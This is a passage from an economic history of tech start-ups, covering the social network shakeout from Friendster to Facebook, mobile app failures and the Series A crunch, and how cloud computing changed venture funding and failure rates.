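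*Web 2.0* (Hempel, 2010) reports that venture funds put almost $4 billion into start-ups building online communities from 2002 to 2007. By comparison, investors had committed $15.1 billion to internet venture funds in the last quarter of 1999 alone. Start-ups needed less money this time, partly because free open-source software had made websites cheaper to build. Cybercultural's *2006 Web Technology Trends* also describes investors as more cautious than in the dot-com boom and valuations as generally lower.

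Unprofitable companies could no longer hold an IPO, so investors hoped that large companies would buy their start-ups instead. They were encouraged when News Corp, Rupert Murdoch's media company, bought MySpace for $580 million in 2005 and Google bought the video site YouTube for $1.65 billion in 2006.

### Why investors expected one or two winners

Unlike many dot-coms, social networks had a real network effect, since a site is of little use to someone whose friends all use other sites. A network of 40 people contains 780 possible pairs of friends and a network of 60 contains 1,770, so 50% more members means more than twice as many possible connections.

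David Hsu, a management professor at the Wharton business school, said in Knowledge at Wharton's *Early Tremors* that he had time to use only one or two social networks. He expected a few very large sites and some specialised ones to do well, and the companies in between to struggle.

A small example shows how a lead can grow. Two sites have 60 and 40 members. Each newcomer asks five friends which site they use and joins the one most of them name. If each friend has a 60% chance of being on the larger site, there is a 68% chance that at least three of the five use it and the newcomer joins it too. The table repeats the calculation each time total membership doubles.

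| Total members | Larger site | Smaller site | Larger site's share | Newcomers who then choose the larger site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 68% |
| 200 | 128 | 72 | 64% | 75% |
| 400 | 278 | 122 | 70% | 83% |
| 800 | 610 | 190 | 76% | 91% |

The larger site's lead grows because newcomers join the site that most of their friends use. If each newcomer instead copied one friend chosen at random, about 60% would join the larger site, and its share would not change.

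The example also assumes that friendships are spread randomly across both sites, but most people's friends live in the same country and often go to the same school. In 2007, Mixi was popular in Japan, Hyves in the Netherlands and Cyworld in South Korea. The model in *Competition between global and local online social networks* (2015) suggests that national networks like these could have survived a global rival if they had gathered enough active users before it arrived. It estimates a 30% probability that every country would have had its own successful network and nothing like Facebook would have existed. That number depends heavily on the model's assumptions, but a strong network effect does not guarantee a single worldwide winner.

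### Friendster and how a network empties

Friendster opened in 2002 as a dating site that introduced people to friends of their friends. It reached 300,000 members by word of mouth before newspapers began covering it in May 2003. Its servers could not cope with the growth, and the site often broke down. Some members had created profiles for celebrities and fictional characters, which many others enjoyed browsing. The company deleted these, along with the profiles of some real people who had used unrealistic photos. According to boyd and Ellison, many early members left because the site kept breaking down, they had lost trust in the company, and they found it awkward to share the site with their bosses and former classmates.

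Each departure makes a social network less useful to the people who stay. Suppose a site has 100 members arranged in a circle, and each is friends with the nearest two people on each side, so everyone has four friends. Members stay as long as they have at least three friends on the site. If one person leaves, four others drop to three friends and stay. If two neighbours leave together, the next person on each side drops to two friends and leaves as well. The person after them then has only two friends and also leaves, and this continues around the circle until the site is empty.

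Real networks are less fragile because they contain tight groups whose members have many friends in common. Garcia, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2013) measured the fragility of several such networks in *Social Resilience in Online Communities*. In their model, each friend on a site brings a member some benefit, and using the site takes some effort. Staying is worthwhile only if the member has more friends than the effort divided by the benefit per friend. A confusing redesign raises that threshold. The researchers removed everyone with too few friends, recounted the remaining members' friends, and repeated this until nobody else would leave.

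Friendster was fairly robust. The number of friends a member needed to stay would have had to rise above 60 before 80% of members left, compared with about 10 for Facebook. The comparison is rough, because the Facebook data covered a sample of only 3 million users and the sampling method may have overstated the number with few connections. Still, the pattern of friendships does not explain why Friendster collapsed and Facebook did not. The researchers gave more importance to design decisions that made the sites better or worse to use.

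After fading in the United States, Friendster became popular in Southeast Asia, where it had 13.7 million monthly visitors in August 2009, compared with 2.1 million in the United States. MOL Global, a Malaysian company, bought it that December for a reported $26.4 million. But a redesign that year coincided with technical problems and the rise of Facebook, and by June 2010 only 10 million active users remained. The network closed in 2011 and reopened as a gaming site.

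Garcia and colleagues reproduced this decline closely by assuming that the number of friends a user needed to stay rose by six a month. However, they chose that rate to match the number of users at the start of the collapse and in June 2010, so the fit is only weak evidence that departures spread this way.

### MySpace and Bebo

MySpace's founders set out in 2003 to attract unhappy Friendster members. When a rumour spread that Friendster would start charging, its members used the site to recommend MySpace and other alternatives. Bands that Friendster had expelled moved to MySpace, and their fans followed. Teenagers, most of whom had never used Friendster, began joining in large numbers in 2004.

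In August 2008, three years after News Corp bought it, MySpace still had nearly twice as many American visitors as Facebook, but a year later Facebook was well ahead. The table uses figures from the research firm comScore, as reported by Knowledge at Wharton. The 2008 figures for every site except MySpace are calculated from the growth rates.

| Site | US visitors, August 2008 (millions) | US visitors, August 2009 (millions) |
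|---|---|---|
| Facebook | about 41 | 92 |
| MySpace | 75.5 | 64.2 |
| Twitter | about 1 | 20.8 |
| LinkedIn | about 5 | 8.7 |
| Ning | about 3 | 5.5 |

Facebook began in early 2004 as a site for Harvard students only, grew through separate college networks and opened to the general public in 2006. It could compete with MySpace, which was larger overall, because students cared mainly about whether their classmates were on a site. At a college where most students used Facebook, it was effectively the larger network.

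*Modeling Website Popularity Competition in the Attention-Activity Marketplace* (2014) attributes MySpace's decline to a change that Facebook made on July 20, 2008, which it estimates reduced the average time people spent on MySpace by 88%. The press at the time often blamed white users and teenagers leaving in 2007, but the paper disputes this because the number of people using MySpace each day was stable that year. The 88% estimate is hard to reconcile with comScore's figures, in which MySpace had lost only 15% of its visitors by August 2009, although these would still count someone who visited once a month.

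MySpace cut 30% of its staff in June 2009. In the first quarter of 2010, it accounted for most of a $150 million loss at News Corp's digital division. News Corp sold MySpace in June 2011 to Specific Media, an advertising company, for a reported $35 million.

Bebo, founded in 2005, rose and fell even faster. It became very popular in Britain, Australia and New Zealand, and AOL, then part of Time Warner, bought it for $850 million in 2008. In June 2010, after Bebo's traffic had fallen 52% in a year, AOL sold it to the investment firm Criterion Capital Partners, reportedly for less than $10 million.

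News Corp and AOL paid a combined $1.43 billion for Myspace and Bebo and sold them for at most about $45 million, or 3% of the price, not counting anything the sites earned in between. The two media companies bore most of the losses. Bebo's original shareholders did extremely well, and a venture fund that sold its stake to AOL would have recorded a success, even though the site was almost worthless two years later.

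### Facebook

In June 2010, Hempel predicted that Facebook would be one of the few social networks to keep its promise to investors. Hempel's article gave an estimate of $1.4 billion for Facebook's revenue that year, but the actual figure was nearly $2 billion. Revenue rose 88% in 2011, to about $3.7 billion, of which 85% came from advertising, according to infoDOCKET's *A Selection of Fast Facts and Stats Found in the Facebook IPO* (2012). By early 2012, the site had 845 million active users.

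Facebook went public in May 2012 at $38 a share, raising $16 billion at a valuation of about $104 billion. By early September the shares had fallen below $18, less than half the IPO price, even though the company's revenue kept growing. People were switching from computers to phones, where Facebook had barely begun to sell advertising. Mobile advertising then grew quickly, and the shares passed $38 again in August 2013.

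Some researchers still expected Facebook to lose its users as MySpace had. In 2014, John Cannarella and Joshua Spechler fitted an epidemic model to the number of Google searches for Facebook, and forecast that the site would lose 80% of its users by 2017. Facebook's data scientists replied at the time that searches were a poor measure of how many people used a site. *Why did some online social networks collapse?* (Garcia, 2021) points out that Facebook had more users than ever in 2021. Garcia and his co-authors had also used searches to measure Friendster's use, but they could check them against a reported number of users, and the two agreed closely.

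### Zynga's dependence on Facebook

Zynga, founded in 2007, made free games for Facebook, such as *FarmVille*. It earned most of its revenue by selling virtual goods to a small minority of players. Because players could invite friends and share their progress, Zynga gained most of its users without paying for advertising. Training the Street's *Zynga's Reliance on Facebook for Sales Spooks Some Investors as IPO Nears* reports that revenue grew almost fivefold in 2010, to $597.5 million. In March 2011, Zynga's board valued its shares at $13.96 each, or about $11.5 billion for the whole company, according to Digital Trends. The company went public that December at $10 a share.

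*Can Zynga break free from Facebook?* (Reuters, 2011) reported that about 95% of Zynga's revenue by then came through Facebook. Without Facebook, Zynga would have had almost no business. Facebook kept 30% of each sale, so when a player spent $10 on virtual goods, Zynga received $7. Facebook depended less on Zynga, but losing it would still have hurt, since Zynga accounted for about 12% of Facebook's revenue in 2011, or roughly $445 million.

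The Los Angeles Times (2012) reported that Zynga wanted to expand beyond Facebook, partly to avoid Facebook's 30% charge on sales. Its contract made this difficult, since it had to launch certain games exclusively on Facebook for up to a year. In 2012, Zynga opened its own gaming site, Zynga.com, but it still had to use Facebook's payment system there and pay the 30% charge.

That November, the two companies changed their agreement so that Facebook's standard terms would apply to Zynga's own gaming network from the end of March 2013, according to Zynga's *Form 10-K* for 2012. These terms limited Zynga's use of Facebook friend lists and messages to promote the network. In December, Facebook also banned games on its site from promoting or linking to outside game sites. Zynga still drew 86% of its 2012 revenue from Facebook, and now had to build an alternative with much less ability to promote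 it on Facebook, which had brought Zynga nearly all its players.

Zynga's shares fell below $3 in the autumn of 2012, partly because of Facebook. Zynga also relied on three games for 55% of its online game revenue that year, so it needed new hits whenever players tired of the old ones. Many players were also moving to phones. Investors who bought at the IPO had lost most of their money, but the company survived until Take-Two Interactive, a larger games publisher, bought it in 2022.

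### Groupon

Groupon, founded in Chicago in 2008, emailed its subscribers a daily discount at a local business. At first, a deal took effect only if enough people bought it, which gave buyers a reason to share it with their friends. If a restaurant offered a $50 meal for $25 and Groupon kept half the money, the restaurant would receive $12.50, which would make sense only if enough of the diners came back and paid full price.

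In late 2010, Groupon reportedly turned down a $6 billion offer from Google. It went public in November 2011 at $20 a share, and a year later the shares cost less than $3. Groupon had grown quickly through sharing but had little network effect, a different weakness from Zynga's dependence on Facebook. A diner could buy the next voucher from one of Groupon's many imitators without losing anything, whereas leaving Facebook meant losing touch with friends there.

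### How many social networks survived

No survival rate for social networks is as sound as the one Goldfarb and his co-authors produced for dot-coms. *Rapid turnover in the Web 2.0 space* (Dawson, 2009) comes closest to tracking a dated list of companies. Dawson selected a group of Web 2.0 companies in May 2007, and a quick check two years later showed that other companies had bought 32.7% of them. His list was not limited to social networks, and he chose the companies as good examples of their kind, so they probably did better than average. An acquisition also does not show that a site lasted, as Bebo's history makes clear.

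*Social networking websites* (Mangani, 2017) examines 224 social networks launched worldwide between 1995 and 2015 to find what made them more likely to close. General-interest networks had three times the closure risk of specialised ones. This fits the network effect, because general-interest sites competed directly with Facebook and specialised ones, such as a site for dog owners, did not.

Mangani also found that being the target of a merger or acquisition more than doubled the risk of closure. Buyers may have managed the sites badly, or the owners of struggling sites may have been more willing to sell. In either case, a survival rate that counted every acquired network as a survivor would be too high.

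In its discussion of comScore's August 2009 figures, Knowledge at Wharton named ten leading or mid-sized networks in the United States: Facebook, MySpace, Twitter, Digg, Classmates.com, MyLife, Bebo, LinkedIn, Ning and Hi5. All ten were still open in June 2010, but by Hempel's account half were in trouble. MySpace was losing money, AOL wanted to sell or close Bebo, and Ning, Hi5 and Digg were variously replacing their chief executives, cutting staff or changing their business. Ning had raised money at a $750 million valuation in the summer of 2009 and cut 40% of its staff the following spring. These were some of the best-known sites in the country, so smaller ones may well have done worse.

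Even a ten-year survival rate could mislead. Friends Reunited, a British site for finding old friends, opened in July 2000 and had around 15 million users at its peak in 2005. It was still open ten years after its launch, although its owners had sold it twice by then. According to the New Statesman (2016), it was worth £5.2 million by 2011, and it closed in February 2016.

### A shakeout in a growing market

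Social networks went through a shakeout, but it was milder than the dot-com bust. Investors had put money in more slowly, and the number of users kept rising when the financial crisis struck in 2008.

The financial crisis made money scarcer. Venture investment in the United States fell by more than a third in 2009, though that figure covers every industry and the drop for social networks may have been different. According to Chen, the Web 2.0 start-ups most at risk as advertisers cut their budgets dated from 2004 to 2007, relied on advertising, and ranked perhaps fifth or lower in their category. They might have had more than 5 million monthly visitors, but those visitors were expensive to serve and brought in little revenue. With more than 40 employees, such a company could spend a $5 million Series A round in under a year. Investors had little reason to give it more money if a much larger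 rival was already pulling ahead.

The five networks in comScore's table grew from a combined total of about 126 million monthly visitors in August 2008 to about 191 million a year later. These totals count people once for each site they visited. By 2011, 65% of American adults who used the internet also used social networks, according to a survey cited by Ellison and boyd (2013). Most of the failing companies had lost their users to Facebook rather than to a general loss of interest in social networks.

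Gil recalls in *Social Products* that many investors who had invested heavily in social networks later avoided them, yet large new ones, including Instagram and WhatsApp, kept appearing at the same pace. In June 2010, with the shakeout well under way, investors were already putting large sums into iPhone apps and social games. Foursquare, an app for telling friends where you were, reportedly had a valuation of around $100 million and just over a million users, or nearly $100 per user.

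## Mobile apps, 2008 to 2017

On July 10, 2008, Apple opened its App Store, where iPhone owners could download programs written by other companies. Customers downloaded more than 10 million apps in the first weekend, according to Apple's *iPhone App Store Downloads Top 10 Million in First Weekend* (2008). Elmer-DeWitt (2009) reported in *Snapshot of the iPhone App Store* that the store had about 500 apps on its opening morning and over 56,000 a year later. By January 2017, it had 2.2 million, according to Apple (2017).

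Some investors committed money before the store opened. In March 2008, the venture firm Kleiner Perkins, an early backer of Google and Amazon, launched the iFund, a $100 million fund for companies writing iPhone software. Two years later, it had committed all of the money to 14 companies, which had attracted another $330 million. The firm then doubled the fund to $200 million, according to MacRumors' *Kleiner Perkins Doubles iFund to $200 Million, Focuses on iPad* (2010). The second $100 million may have been partly publicity. Buyouts' *KP doubles down on iFund* reports that a partner called it new money, but Buyouts could find no regulatory filing showing that the firm had raised it.

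By 2011, Kleiner Perkins had picked 25 companies from 5,000 business plans, or one in 200. AppleInsider's *iFund startups expect 300M downloads, $250M in revenue this year* (2011) lists two exits by then, Pelago and the games maker ngmoco.

### Cheap to build, costly to get noticed

Developers paid Apple only $99 a year to publish apps, plus 30% of their sales, according to Cult of Mac. In return, a single programmer could sell to iPhone owners around the world. Developers who disliked the terms had no other way to reach those customers, because Apple allowed no rival store on the iPhone.

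Low costs also brought in many competitors. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) reports that roughly 200,000 new apps a quarter, or more than 2,000 a day, appeared in each of the two main stores, Apple's and Google's, until the middle of 2017. Phone owners used very few of them. *Real World Longitudinal iOS App Usage Study at Scale* (Kim, Gluck and colleagues, 2019) followed 162,006 iPhones and iPads over four years and found that 90% of iPhone users opened only about 14 to 18 apps a week.

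The stores' popularity charts helped the leaders stay ahead. An app near the top of a chart is easy to find, so more people download it, which keeps it near the top. *The Economics of Builder Saturation in Digital Markets* (2026) simulates this feedback. In the simulation, the top 1% of publishers receive 9% of downloads without the feedback and 69% when it is fairly strong, close to the real App Store figure of about 70%. However, the strength of the feedback could be adjusted to fit the data, so the match does not prove that charts caused the imbalance.

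The real figure comes from the research firm Sensor Tower. *94% of U.S. App Store Revenue Comes From the Top 1%* (Nelson, 2016) gives the firm's estimates for the first quarter of 2016. The averages in the table are calculated from those estimates.

| US App Store, January to March 2016 | Publishers | Share of total | Average per publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, top 1% | 623 | 94% | $2.15 million |
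| Revenue, everyone else | 61,677 | 6% | $1,390 |
| Downloads, top 1% | 1,270 | 70% | 761,000 |
| Downloads, everyone else | 125,730 | 30% | 3,300 |

An income of $1,390 a quarter would not pay one programmer or repay a venture fund. The revenue figures leave out advertising, which brought apps almost twice as much as user payments worldwide in 2016, according to Janßen and colleagues. They also leave out companies such as Uber, which used an app to sell something else. On the other hand, Sensor Tower included only publishers with an app in the store's rankings, so those with the fewest sales are missing. Android stores were just as lopsided. *Beyond Google Play* (2018), which compared Google's store with Chinese ones, found that the top 0.1% of apps had more than half of all downloads on average.

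Publishers whose apps were not in the charts could advertise them. In the third quarter of 2012, Facebook introduced advertisements that prompted people to install an app, according to Facebook (2012). Suppose such an advertisement costs $1 per download, and one user in 50 spends $20. After Apple's 30%, the developer receives $14 for every 50 downloads, or 28 cents each, and loses 72 cents on every new user. A large games company whose users spend five times as much receives $1.40 per download, so it makes a profit at the same price and can afford to bid more.

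### How long apps lasted

In early 2015, Wang, Li and colleagues listed 1,502,180 apps on Google Play, almost everything they could find in the store. When they searched for each app again in September 2017, they could no longer find 791,138 of them, or 52.7% (*Why are Android Apps Removed From Google Play?*, 2018). That is a loss of roughly 26% a year, compared with 14% for the dot-coms that Goldfarb and his co-authors followed.

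Many of the missing apps were junk, but junk apps explain little of the disappearance rate. Wang and colleagues identified 2,122 "spamming" developers, who had each released at least 50 apps without any real success. Together they had 230,771 apps, of which 158,647 disappeared. Excluding these apps lowers the share that disappeared only to about 50%.

Weighting the apps by popularity makes a much larger difference. The missing apps had 14.2 billion of the 89.9 billion installs, so apps with 84% of all installs were still available. However, 503 of the missing apps had more than a million downloads each.

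These figures cover apps, so they don't give a failure rate for companies. The 338,670 developers in the 2015 list had an average of more than four apps each, and a healthy company may withdraw or replace an old app. When the browser company Opera released its Opera Mini app under a new technical name, the old version looked like a closure until the researchers corrected for such cases. Google also removed apps that broke its rules, and Wang and colleagues usually could not tell whether Google or the developer had removed an app.

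An app can also outlast the business behind it, because keeping it in the store takes almost no work. *Demystifying Removed Apps in iOS App Store* (2021) found that half of the apps removed from Apple's store had been available for more than 1,000 days, and that many were out of date. Some of the roughly 500 apps available when the store opened lasted until 2017, when Apple removed those written for older processors, according to MacStories' *A Decade on the App Store* (2018). Instapaper, which saves articles to read later, was still being actively developed after ten years, but its creator no longer ran it.

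The number of apps on Google Play then fell by about 32% in 2018, with no sign that a similar share of app companies closed. Janßen and colleagues blame the European Union's new privacy law, which took effect that May and made apps more expensive to run. *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* (2022) argues that their study has no comparison group and probably overestimates the law's effect.

### Color, Secret and Yik Yak

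In March 2011, Color Labs launched an app for instantly sharing photos and videos with friends and strangers, and it raised $41 million that year. The company had spent $350,000 on the web address color.com, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Bill Nguyen's new Silicon Valley start-up, Color* (2011). In October 2012, VentureBeat (2012) reported that the board and main shareholders had voted to close the business, which had only 440,000 monthly users. Investors had put in about $93 per monthly user.

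The app stopped working at the end of that year. Apple reportedly paid $7 million for Color's 20 technical staff and some of its intellectual property, according to PetaPixel's *Photo-Sharing App Color Shutting Down, Sold for $7M After Raising $41M* (2012). That was 17% of the $41 million Color had raised. If its investors had paid in smaller rounds, they could have seen how few people were using the app before committing most of the money.

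Secret, an app that let people post anonymously, opened in early 2014 and had reached 15 million users by the time it announced its closure on April 29, 2015, according to Hackett (2015), in *Secret's out*. It had raised $35 million, including a $25 million Series B in July 2014 that valued it at $100 million. Primack (2015) reported in *Secret shutdown* that about $6 million of that round went to the two founders. Investors were expected to get back around $10 million. If these figures are right, the company received about $29 million and spent about $19 million of it in little more than a year, and investors recovered about 29% of their money.

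Secret was unusual in returning money to its investors. A failing start-up typically spends its remaining cash on a different product, according to CNNMoney's *'Secret' app shuts down and (surprise!) gives investors money back* (2015). Instagram itself had grown out of Burbn, an app for telling friends where you were. By closing early, Secret gave up the chance to try another product, but its investors got part of their money back.

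Yik Yak, an anonymous messaging app popular at American colleges, raised more money than either of them and returned less to its investors. It launched in 2013, and a round led by Sequoia Capital in November 2014 valued it at $400 million. Its growth stalled soon afterwards, according to *Once-Hot Yik Yak Lays Off 60% of Employees* (Morris, 2016). By April 2017, it was looking for a buyer, and Griffith (2017) reported that none of the possible deals would give investors a return on the $73.5 million they had put in.

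Yik Yak announced at the end of that month that it was closing. The payments company Square hired Yik Yak's engineers. *Yik Yak Officially Calls It Quits* (Morris, 2017) gives the price as less than $3 million, while Rappler cites a regulatory filing by Square that gives it as $1 million. From the sale, investors therefore recovered between 1% and 4% of what the company had raised.

### Instagram and WhatsApp

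Facebook bought the two most famous successes of the period. On April 9, 2012, Facebook (2012) announced that it would pay about $1 billion in cash and shares for Instagram, a photo-sharing app. Facebook's share price fell to about $18 before the deal closed, which reduced the final price to $715 million. According to The Next Web, Facebook paid $300 million in cash, 12 million shares to outside stockholders, and 11 million shares that Instagram's employees would receive over three years.

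WhatsApp, a messaging service, cost far more. In February 2014, Facebook agreed to pay $16 billion for it, plus $3 billion in shares that WhatsApp's founders and employees would receive over four years (Facebook, 2014). WhatsApp had more than 450 million monthly users, so the $19 billion total came to about $42 per user, less than half of what Color's investors had spent per user. Messaging also has a strong network effect, which made WhatsApp a possible threat to Facebook as well as a valuable business.

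Both apps continued after the sale, but none of the five companies here survived as an independent business. Two survived if a continuing product counts as survival, and four did if any purchase counts, because Apple bought parts of Color and Square bought parts of Yik Yak, although both apps closed.

### The Series A crunch

Most app start-ups were too obscure for anyone to report their closure. Many raised a small seed round and then could not raise a Series A. Investors began calling this the Series A crunch in about 2012. It affected young technology companies of all kinds, though 68% of the seed-funded companies were in the internet sector.

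The research firm CB Insights counted 4,056 seed investments in American technology companies from the start of 2009 to late 2012. The table uses the firm's quarterly averages as given in Crowdfund Insider's *Do the Math and More Than 1,100 Startups Could Be Stranded*. The 2009 Series A figure comes from *Series A crunch* (Primack, 2012), which reports that seed and Series A rounds were almost equally common that year.

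| Year | Seed rounds per quarter | Series A rounds per quarter | Series A rounds per 100 seed rounds a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 118 | about 118 | – |
| 2010 | 193 | 129 | 109 |
| 2011 | 266 | 176 | 91 |
| 2012, first three quarters | 468 | 187 | 70 |

The last column compares each year with the one before because companies usually raised their next round 12 to 18 months after their seed round. Series A funding grew by 45% between 2010 and 2012, but seed funding more than doubled. If Series A rounds had stayed at 187 a quarter in 2013, there would have been only 40 Series A rounds for every 100 companies seeded in 2012.

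CB Insights estimated how many companies this would leave without money. Investors had seeded 2,283 companies since the third quarter of 2011. Of these, 102 had already raised another round and 212 had been bought, which left 1,969. In the past, 39.4% of seeded companies had raised more money. At that rate, 776 of the 1,969 would do so and 1,193 would not. The number that would not was about 1,000 at a rate of 49.5% and just over 1,400 at a rate of 27%.

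The estimate assumes that seeded companies would raise more money at roughly the same rate as before, so the number of stranded companies is large mainly because so many were seeded. But the past rate dated from years when Series A rounds were much more plentiful relative to seed rounds, and some Series A rounds went to companies that had never raised seed money. With only 40 Series A rounds per 100 seeded companies, the rate could stay at 39.4% only if nearly all of those rounds went to seeded companies, or if more seeded companies found other kinds of funding.

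Many did find other funding, at least for a while. The law firm Fenwick & West surveyed seed-funded companies, mainly in internet, software and media. It found that 45% of those seeded in 2010 had raised a Series A by the end of the following year, compared with 27% of those seeded in 2011. But the share that raised a second seed round rose from 12% to 23%, according to SiliconANGLE's *Data* (2013). If no company raised both kinds of round, the share that raised more money fell only from 57% to 50%.

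These second seed rounds kept companies alive, but the companies still needed a Series A. In *Series A Crunch*, Gil (2011) described start-ups that had wanted $5 million, raised $500,000 to $1.5 million instead, and planned to try for a Series A the next year. They would then compete with all the companies seeded in the meantime. A company that spent $100,000 a month could last another 5 to 15 months on that money, so many closures probably came well after the worst of the crunch.

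### How many of the companies survived

CB Insights also followed more than 1,100 American technology companies that raised their first seed round between 2008 and 2010. The group includes Instagram but is not limited to app companies. By the end of August 2018, 48% had raised a second round and 15% had raised a fourth. By then, 30% had gone public or been bought by another company, about 67% had closed or stopped raising money, and the remaining 3% or so were presumably still looking for an exit.

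CB Insights could not separate the companies that had closed from those that had become profitable enough to do without investors, so its figures give only a minimum survival rate. At least a third of the companies survived for roughly eight to ten years, if acquired companies count as survivors, even those sold for very little.

These companies also raised their seed money before the rush of 2011 and 2012. Hathaway (2018) compared American start-ups five years after their first venture round and found that later groups were less likely to raise another, with the sharpest decline at the second round. The crunch therefore seems to have left more companies without further funding, but the share that found a buyer or went public stayed about flat.

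### Why the enthusiasm faded

Investors' interest in apps faded gradually, without a crash like the one in 2000. Meanwhile, people kept spending more on apps. Worldwide revenue from paid downloads and in-app purchases rose 35% in 2017, to $58.6 billion (Morris, 2018, *App Store and Play Store Mobile App Revenue Rose 35% in 2017*). By then, some commentators had been calling apps dead for a couple of years. They could be right even though revenue was rising, because most of it went to a few large publishers and a new company had little chance of joining them.

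Venture investment in the United States fell by 10% in 2012, during the crunch, and the number of deals fell by 6%, according to Bazini Hopp's *Where Have All the Big VC Deals Gone?* (2013). The dip was brief. By Hathaway's count, the number of companies raising their first venture round grew by more than 150% between 2009 and 2014, then dropped about 25% over the next three years. In 2017 it was still nearly 90% higher than in 2009.

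Over the decade, worldwide venture investment rose more than sixfold, so the money did not leave technology. These totals don't separate app companies from the rest, so it is impossible to say exactly how much moved elsewhere. CB Insights' group gives some idea of where it went. The companies in it that reached valuations of at least $1 billion included Uber, Airbnb, the workplace messaging company Slack and the payments company Stripe. Customers could use several of these services through an app, but the companies earned their money from rides, lodging, business software and payments.

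## Cloud software, from 2006 through the 2021 boom and the closures after it

App start-ups could begin on a small seed round partly because they no longer had to buy computers. In the 1990s, an internet company needed its own servers, databases and networking equipment before it had any customers. From 2006, a start-up could use cloud computing, renting storage and computing power from Amazon over the internet and paying only for what it used.

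Software companies were also moving from selling copies of their programs to selling subscriptions. Customers no longer had to install the program, because the company ran it and they used it through a web browser. This model is called software as a service, or SaaS. Salesforce, whose software keeps track of a business's customers and sales, was selling subscriptions before Amazon began renting out servers, but rented servers made it much cheaper for others to follow.

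### What Amazon's launch changed

Amazon, which had built its computer systems to run its own online shop, began renting out storage in the spring of 2006 and computing power that autumn. *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) quotes the investor Marc Andreessen's estimate that start-ups were paying between a hundredth and a thousandth of the 1990s price for each unit of computing. Much of that drop would have happened without cloud services, because hardware gets cheaper every year.

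In the long run, renting servers usually costs more than owning them, since the provider has to make a profit. Dropbox, a file-storage company founded in 2007, kept its customers' files on Amazon's servers until 2015 and then moved them to its own to save money. Renting helps most at the beginning, when nobody knows whether customers will want the product, because a start-up that fails after six months can stop paying.

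A cheaper start also changes which companies are worth funding. In an example from the paper, a start-up needs $4 million to test its idea and has a 20% chance of passing the test. If it passes, investors put in another $10 million for a 40% chance of selling the company for $100 million. At that stage, the chance of a sale is worth $40 million, or $30 million after subtracting the new investment. A 20% chance of reaching that stage is worth $6 million, so the test is worth funding if it costs $4 million.

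If the start-up had only a 10% chance of passing, the bet would be worth $3 million and investors would turn it down. But if renting servers cuts the cost of the test to $2 million, they should accept, even though nine out of ten such companies will fail the test. The failure rate then goes up even though investors are no more careless than before.

### Comparing industries before and after 2006

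To find out whether this happened, Ewens and his co-authors studied 8,961 American start-ups that raised their first venture money between 2002 and 2010. Many other things changed between the years before and after Amazon's launch, so they could not rely on comparing those years alone. They divided the start-ups' industries into two groups by how often companies described themselves with words such as "online" and "web". The cloud was likely to help eight industries, including software and retail. The other 19, including drugs, medical devices and semiconductors, had much less use for rented servers.

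The researchers then measured how much more the first group changed than the second. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the cloud. Nobody can prove that, but the two groups had followed similar trends before 2006.

| Start-ups receiving their first venture money | Industries helped by the cloud | Other industries |
|---|---|---|
| Per year, 2002–2005 | about 375 | about 350 |
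| Per year, 2006–2010 | over 700 | about 450 |
| Increase | about 90% | about 30% |

The average first round in industries that the cloud helped shrank by about 20% relative to other industries. Among companies that survived at least three years, the difference in funding had disappeared by the third year, so the cloud mostly let start-ups postpone spending until they knew more about their chances.

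Investors also supervised the new companies less closely. Those active before 2006 became about a fifth less likely to take a board seat in a first round. The drop across all investors was smaller and could have arisen by chance. The founders they backed were about two years younger on average, and fewer had started a company before, so investors gave less guidance to people who probably needed more. The paper uses the nickname "spray and pray" for this approach, in which a fund makes many small investments and abandons most of them. Accelerators, which train groups of new founders for a few months, provided some of the missing guidance. The first, Y Combinator, opened in 2005.

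By the end of 2015, five to thirteen years after their first funding, 51% of the start-ups in the whole sample had gone out of business. The researchers treated acquisitions as exits rather than failures. The 51% may include some dormant companies, because it is much closer to Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's 55%, which included them, than to their 27%.

The evidence that the cloud itself raised the failure rate is weaker than the paper's introduction suggests. Among companies backed by the established investors, the failure rate rose by about 5 percentage points more in industries helped by the cloud than in others, but among all companies the difference was only about 1 point, too small to distinguish from chance.

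There is better evidence that investors were backing more long shots, as we'd expect from the example. When a long shot passes its first test, its value should jump further than a safer company's, because investors had expected it to fail. In the helped industries, the increase in value between the first and second rounds became about 20% larger. But the researchers knew both valuations for only 1,066 of the 8,961 start-ups.

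The results barely changed when the researchers left out 2009, the worst year of the financial crisis for venture investment, or companies that made mobile apps. Free open-source software is harder to rule out, and the researchers accept that it may have contributed. Whatever the causes, start-ups were raising far more first rounds without a matching rise in second rounds, which led to the Series A crunch.

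### A few giants in computing, many companies in applications

Cloud computing is two businesses, and competition works differently in each. Amazon, Microsoft and Google came to dominate the business of renting out computing power. Companies selling the applications that run on it did not face the same pressure to be enormous.

Companies that rent out computing benefit from size because their customers are busy at different times. Suppose ten companies each need 20 servers on an ordinary day and 100 on their busiest day. If each owns its servers, they need 1,000 in total. If their busiest days never coincide, a cloud company can serve all ten with 280 servers, 100 for the company having its busiest day and 20 for each of the other nine. Adding more customers smooths demand further, and the largest cloud companies can also design their own equipment and bargain for cheaper electricity. A start-up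 would have to spend billions of dollars on data centres to compete.

Applications divide into hundreds of smaller markets. Payroll software doesn't compete with software for running a dental practice, and neither has a strong network effect to draw everyone to one company. Customers also tend to stay, because leaving means moving years of records and retraining staff. Several companies, including mediocre ones, can therefore survive in the same market.

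Ewens and colleagues' results offer some indirect support. Even before 2006, start-ups in the industries that the cloud would help were about 13 percentage points less likely to fail than start-ups in other industries, after adjusting for broad industry, location and investor. Among companies backed by established investors, they were still about 8 points less likely to fail after failures rose. But those industries also include online shops and social networks, so the figures don't show the survival rate of subscription software alone.

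### Why a weak software company can linger

A subscription business keeps collecting money after it stops growing. Suppose a company collects $5 million a year from subscriptions, spends $8 million, and cannot raise another round. It lays off its sales team, stops developing new features, and cuts its annual costs to $3.5 million. It wins no new customers, and its revenue falls by 10% a year.

The company takes in $4.5 million in the first year after the cuts, then $4.05 million and $3.65 million in the next two. Its profit over those three years totals $1.7 million, just enough to cover its losses over the following three, so it lasts six years without a new customer. If customers left at 40% a year, it would start losing money in the first year.

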